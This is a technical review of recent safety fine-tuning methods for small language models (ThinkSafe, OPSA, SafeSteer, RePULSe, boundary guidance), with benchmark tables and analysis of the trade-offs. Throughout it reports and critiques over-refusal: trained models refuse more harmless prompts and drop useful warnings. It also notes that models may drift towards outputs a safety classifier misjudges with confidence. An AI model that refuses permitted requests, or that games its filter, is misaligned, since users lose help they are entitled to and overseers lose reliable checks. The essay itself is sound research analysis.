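Developers often make a model safer by training it on safe answers that a larger model wrote. The smaller model then learns whatever those answers have in common, including features unrelated to safety. Suppose that before training, the smaller model opens 20 percent of its safe answers with a disclaimer, while the larger model opens 80 percent of its safe answers that way. A safety filter accepts answers with or without a disclaimer, so if training succeeds completely, the smaller model will open 80 percent of its answers with one.

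Training on the model's own filtered answers should change the model less than training on the larger model's answers, because exact filtering gives the fully safe distribution closest to the unmodified model. By the same KL identity, training on the larger model's answers adds divergence, 0.83 nats in this example. The amount depends on how different the two models' safe answers are, regardless of the models' sizes.

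Lee and colleagues trained two small reasoning models, Qwen3-1.7B and R1-Distill-1.5B (which DeepSeek trained on R1's worked solutions), on safety data that the other had written. Qwen's average score on four reasoning benchmarks fell by 22.6 points with R1-Distill's data, compared with 0.5 points with its own. R1-Distill also lost reasoning ability when trained on Qwen's data, but its combined rate of harmful answers and false refusals fell by 14.3 points, compared with 8 points with its own data. Training on another model's answers can therefore improve safety more than training on a model's own answers, but it can also reduce reasoning ability more.

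### ThinkSafe

Lee and colleagues' method, ThinkSafe, builds its training data once, from a frozen copy of the unmodified model:

1. Put an instruction to refuse in front of each harmful prompt, and leave harmless prompts as they are.
2. Let the frozen copy answer, including its reasoning.
3. Discard the answers that the classifier Llama-Guard-3 rejects.
4. Remove the instruction, and train the model to make the remaining answers more probable.

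The main tests covered seven Qwen3 and R1-Distill models with up to 8 billion parameters. The five baselines included SafeChain, which trains on answers from a much larger model, R1-Distill-Llama-70B. The table gives the average rate of harmful answers on three benchmarks and average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks:

| Model | Harmful: original | SafeChain | ThinkSafe | Reasoning: original | SafeChain | ThinkSafe |
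|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 62.6% | 60.4% | 37.4% | 45.0% | 39.9% | 44.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0% | 38.9% | 5.6% | 76.1% | 78.7% | 78.4% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 67.0% | 61.0% | 55.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% | 57.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 52.0% | 44.4% | 24.9% | 67.7% | 64.1% | 67.6% |

Llama-Guard-3 both filtered the data and scored the results, but filtering with a different classifier, WildGuard, gave nearly the same scores. On XSTest, a set of 250 harmless questions that look dangerous, refusals rose by two to five in six of the seven models.

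ThinkSafe's training data differ from exact filtering partly because the instruction to refuse changes the mix of safe answers to harmful prompts. If the accepted answers were split equally between refusals and helpful safe alternatives without the instruction, and 95 percent were refusals with it, the extra divergence would be 0.49 nats.

The other difference affects harmless prompts. Lee and colleagues sampled the training answers at a temperature of 0.6, which favours likely tokens. If one token is twice as likely as another, sampling at 0.6 makes it 3.2 times as likely. If a model learned those proportions perfectly and was then run at 0.6 again, as in the tests, the token would be 6.9 times as likely. Training on a model's own answers can therefore reduce variety even if the filter rejects nothing.

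Lee and colleagues report that ThinkSafe's data was much more predictable to the original Qwen3-1.7B than a rival dataset, with a perplexity of 1.55 against 7.35. But low perplexity isn't evidence of fidelity, since repetitive answers would also be predictable.

Under their theory, the share of harmless-prompt answers with any given property can change by at most the share that the filter rejects plus √(δ/2), where δ is the KL divergence from the filtered distribution to the trained model. The filter rejected only 0.7 percent of Qwen3-8B's harmless-prompt answers. However, nobody measured δ, and once it reaches 2 nats the limit allows any change. A 2,000-token answer reaches 2 nats with an average divergence of 0.001 nats per token.

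A variant of ThinkSafe protects harmless answers more directly by matching the original model's probabilities for every possible next token instead of only the sampled one. On Qwen3-0.6B, this raised average reasoning accuracy from 44.0 to 45.5 percent and improved safety.

### On-policy self-distillation

ThinkSafe's examples stay fixed as the model changes, whereas on-policy training uses text that the current model writes. Fu, Yu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reducing the Safety Tax in LLM Safety Alignment with On-Policy Self-Distillation* that this difference matters because a model's first few tokens usually determine whether it refuses or complies, while training on fixed examples gives every token equal weight. They found that, on 500 harmful prompts, the next-token distributions of Qwen3-0.6B and a safety-instructed copy differed most over the first ten tokens.

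Their method, OPSA, works as follows:

1. The model in training answers a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model, the teacher, reads the same prompt and answer with an extra instruction in front. On harmful prompts the instruction permits only a brief refusal, and on harmless prompts it forbids refusals and safety disclaimers.
3. At each token, training moves the model's next-token probabilities towards the teacher's.

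The loss weights KL(teacher‖student) and KL(student‖teacher) equally and sums them over the tokens of the answer. Fu and colleagues chose the refusal instruction from 30 candidates by counting how often each turned an unsafe answer into a safe one.

They compared OPSA with the original models, SafeChain and their own reproduction of ThinkSafe, using the same prompts. The table shows average rates on three harmful and two harmless sets of prompts:

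| Model | Harmful: original | ThinkSafe | OPSA | Harmless refused: original | ThinkSafe | OPSA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.9% | 19.0% | 15.4% | 1.7% | 14.8% | 6.4% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 49.2% | 13.8% | 3.9% | 0.2% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Qwen3-8B | 27.3% | 1.1% | 1.9% | 0.8% | 8.1% | 6.2% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | 73.3% | 42.0% | 32.3% | 0.7% | 13.9% | 6.3% |
| R1-Distill-8B | 54.8% | 10.0% | 8.8% | 0.3% | 8.0% | 4.1% |

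Average accuracy on reasoning and coding was 67.9 percent with OPSA, 64.8 percent with ThinkSafe and 68.3 percent for the original models. Models trained with OPSA also refused fewer harmless prompts on average than those trained with ThinkSafe, but in all five cases they refused more than the original model.

The rate of false refusals depended heavily on the choice of harmless prompts. After OPSA training, Qwen3-1.7B refused 2.9 percent of the harmless prompts from XSTest and 20.8 percent of those from WildJailbreak. The reproduced ThinkSafe version of Qwen3-8B refused 1.3 percent and 14.9 percent, respectively. Lee and colleagues tested false refusals only on XSTest, so their low figures probably understate how often their models refuse harmless prompts. The comparison is imperfect, however, because Fu and colleagues trained all the weights instead of a small added set.

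OPSA's instructions can change the mix of answers a model gives even if training works perfectly. The teacher avoids disclaimers on harmless prompts, so the student learns to drop even useful warnings. On harmful prompts, the instruction rules out safer alternatives and educational answers, which exact filtering would keep.

### The effect of KL direction

In a separate experiment on Qwen3-0.6B, Fu and colleagues kept everything else the same and varied the loss:

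| Loss | Harmful answers | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Equal mixture (OPSA's default) | 15.42% | 6.41% |
| Forward only, KL(teacher‖student) | 11.83% | 10.25% |
| Reverse only, KL(student‖teacher) | 13.55% | 8.49% |

Compared with OPSA's default mixture, forward KL alone lowered harmfulness by 3.59 points and raised false refusals by 3.84 points. The original model gave harmful answers 65.9 percent of the time and refused 1.7 percent of harmless prompts. In a separate comparison on the same model, OPSA's default mixture was 3.60 points less harmful than ThinkSafe.

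Fu and colleagues prefer the mixture of forward and reverse KL because it refuses fewer harmless prompts. They attribute the trade-off to forward KL suppressing harmful answers more aggressively and reverse KL better preserving helpful ones. But the mixture was the most harmful and refused least, whereas it should fall between the two pure versions if direction alone explained the results. The experiment used one small model and one training run per loss, so it can't establish a general effect of KL direction.

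### SafeSteer

Li, An and colleagues (2026), in *SafeSteer*, try to protect ordinary answers by training on the probabilities of only 50 tokens. Their method combines activation steering with on-policy training:

1. Compute a refusal direction from 160 harmful and 160 harmless instructions, and add it to the original model's activations. This creates a teacher that refuses almost everything.
2. Let the teacher refuse harmless prompts, and find the tokens whose probability the steering raises most. At each position the top 200 tokens get a vote, and the 50 tokens with the most votes form the set S.
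3. Let the model in training answer 100 harmful prompts, eight times each.
4. At each position, move its probabilities for the tokens in S towards the teacher's.

With q for the student and a for the teacher, the loss at each position is

Σ q(v) log [q(v)/a(v)], summed over the tokens v in S

The set includes words such as "sorry", "illegal" and "unethical". Because the sum leaves out the rest of the vocabulary, it is no longer a KL divergence, and copying the teacher doesn't minimise it. Each term is smallest when the student gives the token about 37 percent of the teacher's probability. So even at the minimum, the student leaves at least 63 percent of its probability on other tokens. When Li and colleagues rescaled the 50 probabilities to sum to one, the average capability score of Llama-3.2-3B fell from 62.9 to 58.1.

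They compared SafeSteer with five training methods, including DPO on mixed safety and helpfulness data. This table shows results with greedy decoding, averaged over seven safety and five capability benchmarks:

| Model | Harmful: original | SafeSteer | Capability: original | SafeSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 2.87% | 0.91% | 71.7 | 71.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.59% | 1.48% | 68.9 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 5.26% | 4.06% | 63.6 | 62.9 |
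| Llama-3-8B | 3.75% | 3.54% | 63.6 | 63.2 |

SafeSteer was the safest method on both Qwen models, but the gain on Llama-3-8B was very small. On Llama-3.2-3B, the side effect was much larger with sampling than with greedy decoding. The model's average score on mathematics and programming fell from 41.2 to 32.0 when the researchers sampled at temperature 1, but only from 45.6 to 44.9 with greedy decoding. The most likely tokens had mostly stayed the same, while the rest of the distribution had become less reliable.

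Li and colleagues also searched for refusal phrases in answers to 805 harmless prompts. The share of answers containing one rose from 2.2 to 4.0 percent on Qwen3-4B and from 1.4 to 2.7 percent on Qwen2.5-7B, and barely changed on the Llama models. They conclude that SafeSteer doesn't cause over-refusal. The two increases amount to only 11 to 14 answers each, and may reflect more cautionary language rather than more refusals, because the phrase list includes words such as "illegal" that can appear in a full answer.

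The loss has no term for harmless prompts. Restricting the loss to 50 tokens doesn't prevent changes in the probabilities of other tokens, because all the probabilities depend on the same weights and must sum to one.

### RePULSe

Ordinary reinforcement learning directly discourages a bad answer only when the model happens to produce it. An answer with a probability of one in a million would appear about once in a thousand batches of 1,000 samples. Zhao, Brekelmans and colleagues (2025), in *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference*, train a second model to find such answers. With p for the current model and r for the reward, their method, RePULSe, looks for answers from

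σ(y) ∝ p(y) × exp[−k r(y)]

where a larger k concentrates the search on lower rewards. Each training step has four parts:

1. Sample answers from the main model and apply ordinary reinforcement learning, with a KL penalty for leaving the original model.
2. Sample answers from the second model and weight them so that they approximately follow σ.
3. Lower the main model's probability of those answers, with a strength α.
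4. Train the second model to match σ more closely, since σ changes with the main model.

The realistic tests used SmolLM-135M-Instruct with answers of up to 20 tokens and Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with answers of up to 100. The training prompts mixed adversarial and ordinary requests. Zhao and colleagues compared RePULSe with PPO, REINFORCE (a simpler reinforcement learning algorithm), variants of REINFORCE that penalise low rewards more heavily, and a version of RePULSe without the second model.

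RePULSe offered a better trade-off than the baselines between average return, which is reward minus the KL penalty, and the share of answers below a very low reward threshold. For SmolLM, this advantage appeared mainly where bad answers were already rare. RePULSe used half as many updates to the main model, to offset the computation needed for the second one. Adversarial attacks also seemed to succeed less often, but this test covered only ten prompts.

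The plots combine harmful and harmless prompts, so they don't show what happened to ordinary answers. Average return includes a KL penalty, but models with equal KL divergence can have very different compositions.

The search also finds harmless answers if the reward model gives them low scores. With k = 1, an answer that scores 5 points lower than an equally likely one is 148 times as likely to be selected for suppression. Mire and colleagues found that reward models often give lower scores to texts in African-American English, so a method like RePULSe could target harmless answers in that dialect for suppression. Evaluating the result with the same reward model would make this look like an improvement.

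### Boundary guidance

Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, train a model to work well with a safety classifier that filters its answers. If t is the classifier's probability that an answer is unsafe, and the filter blocks answers at 0.5 or above, their reward is

r(y) = u(y) + |t(y) − 0.5|

where u is a helpfulness score from a reward model. The second term rewards answers that the classifier finds clearly safe or clearly unsafe. The reasoning is that showing an answer becomes less valuable as t rises, while blocking it becomes more valuable. At the best threshold the two are equally good, so answers there are worth least to the system.

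Ball and Haupt trained four models on 7,880 jailbreak, harmful and ordinary prompts, with Llama Guard 2 as the filter. GPT-4.1 rated helpfulness from 1 to 4 and harm from 0 to 3, with a blocked answer counting as 1 and 0. The table compares the original models with training on the reward model alone and on the full reward, always with the filter running:

| Model | Helpfulness: original | Reward model only | Full reward | Harm: original | Reward model only | Full reward |
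|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 2.13 | 2.38 | 2.26 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.72 | 2.76 | 2.75 | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.04 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 2.63 | 2.65 | 2.66 | 0.07 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2.77 | 2.79 | 2.71 | 0.14 | 0.05 | 0.03 |

The full reward made every model less harmful, but training on the reward model alone did about as well, except on Gemma. On the three larger models, the boundary term also worked without the reward model, but Gemini 2.5 Flash rated these boundary-only versions less favourably and rated two of the three as less helpful. The smallest model refused nearly everything when trained on the boundary term alone.

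An invented example shows how the system can improve while legitimate borderline content disappears. Suppose a model's stories fall into four groups, and training reaches the KL-regularised optimum for the boundary term alone with β = 0.1:

| Classifier's score t | Filter's decision | Share before | Share after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | Show | 60% | 85.0% |
| 0.45 | Show | 20% | 0.5% |
| 0.55 | Block | 10% | 0.3% |
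| 0.95 | Block | 10% | 14.2% |

The filter now blocks 14 percent of stories instead of 20, and almost no stories score near its threshold. But stories scoring 0.45, which the filter alone would have shown, fall from a quarter of what readers see to well under 1 percent. Some of the missing stories were probably unsafe, but others may have been legitimate crime stories or frank accounts of abuse.

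The real scores moved in the same direction. On jailbreak prompts, the share of Qwen2.5-7B's answers with t between 0.1 and 0.9 fell from 13 to 3 percent, and on harmful prompts from 13 to 2 percent. Helpfulness on harmful prompts also fell in the three larger models, from 2.89 to 2.56 in Qwen2.5-14B. This drop could mean fewer harmful answers, more blocked ones or fewer safe explanations. Nobody labelled the uncertain answers as legitimate or harmful, so the share of lost answers that were legitimate is unknown.

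Ball and Haupt acknowledge that the model may also move towards outputs that the classifier misclassifies with high confidence. Their theorem assigns a value to each answer separately, so it can't account for the loss of a whole kind of answer.

### What benchmark scores and refusal rates leave out

The benchmark results are reasonable evidence that ThinkSafe, OPSA and SafeSteer mostly preserve the abilities tested, but they don't show that the mix of answers stayed the same. A model can remain as accurate in mathematics while using one solution method where it used to use five. ThinkSafe raised Qwen3-4B's reasoning accuracy from 74.5 to 77.2 percent, so its answers to harmless questions did change.

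Refusal rates measure only one category of output. Helpfulness ratings can miss a loss of variety, because a judge can score many versions of one story as highly as a varied set of stories.

Li and colleagues come closer to comparing distributions. They plotted the internal states of the original model, the steered teacher and the trained model at the end of each of 300 ordinary prompts. The original and trained models overlapped almost completely. But the plot reduces thousands of dimensions to two, and those two probably reflect mainly the large gap between the steered teacher and the other models. The plot also covers only states from before the answer begins, so it can't show differences that develop later.

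The main results of the five papers lack several measurements that would test composition directly:

- the shares of topics, views, styles and warnings in answers to harmless prompts, before and after training
- the variety of repeated answers to the same harmless prompt, including variety within each category
- the difference between two independent sets of answers from the original model, as a baseline for chance variation
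- the same measurements under exact filtering, to separate unavoidable changes from those that training adds
- the classifier's or reward model's errors on harmless text about different groups and in different dialects

These tests need many more answers than a typical benchmark provides. Researchers would need about 900 independent answers from each model to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall in a category's share from 20 to 15 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level. They would need about 4,700 to detect a fall from 1 to 0.5 percent with the same reliability.
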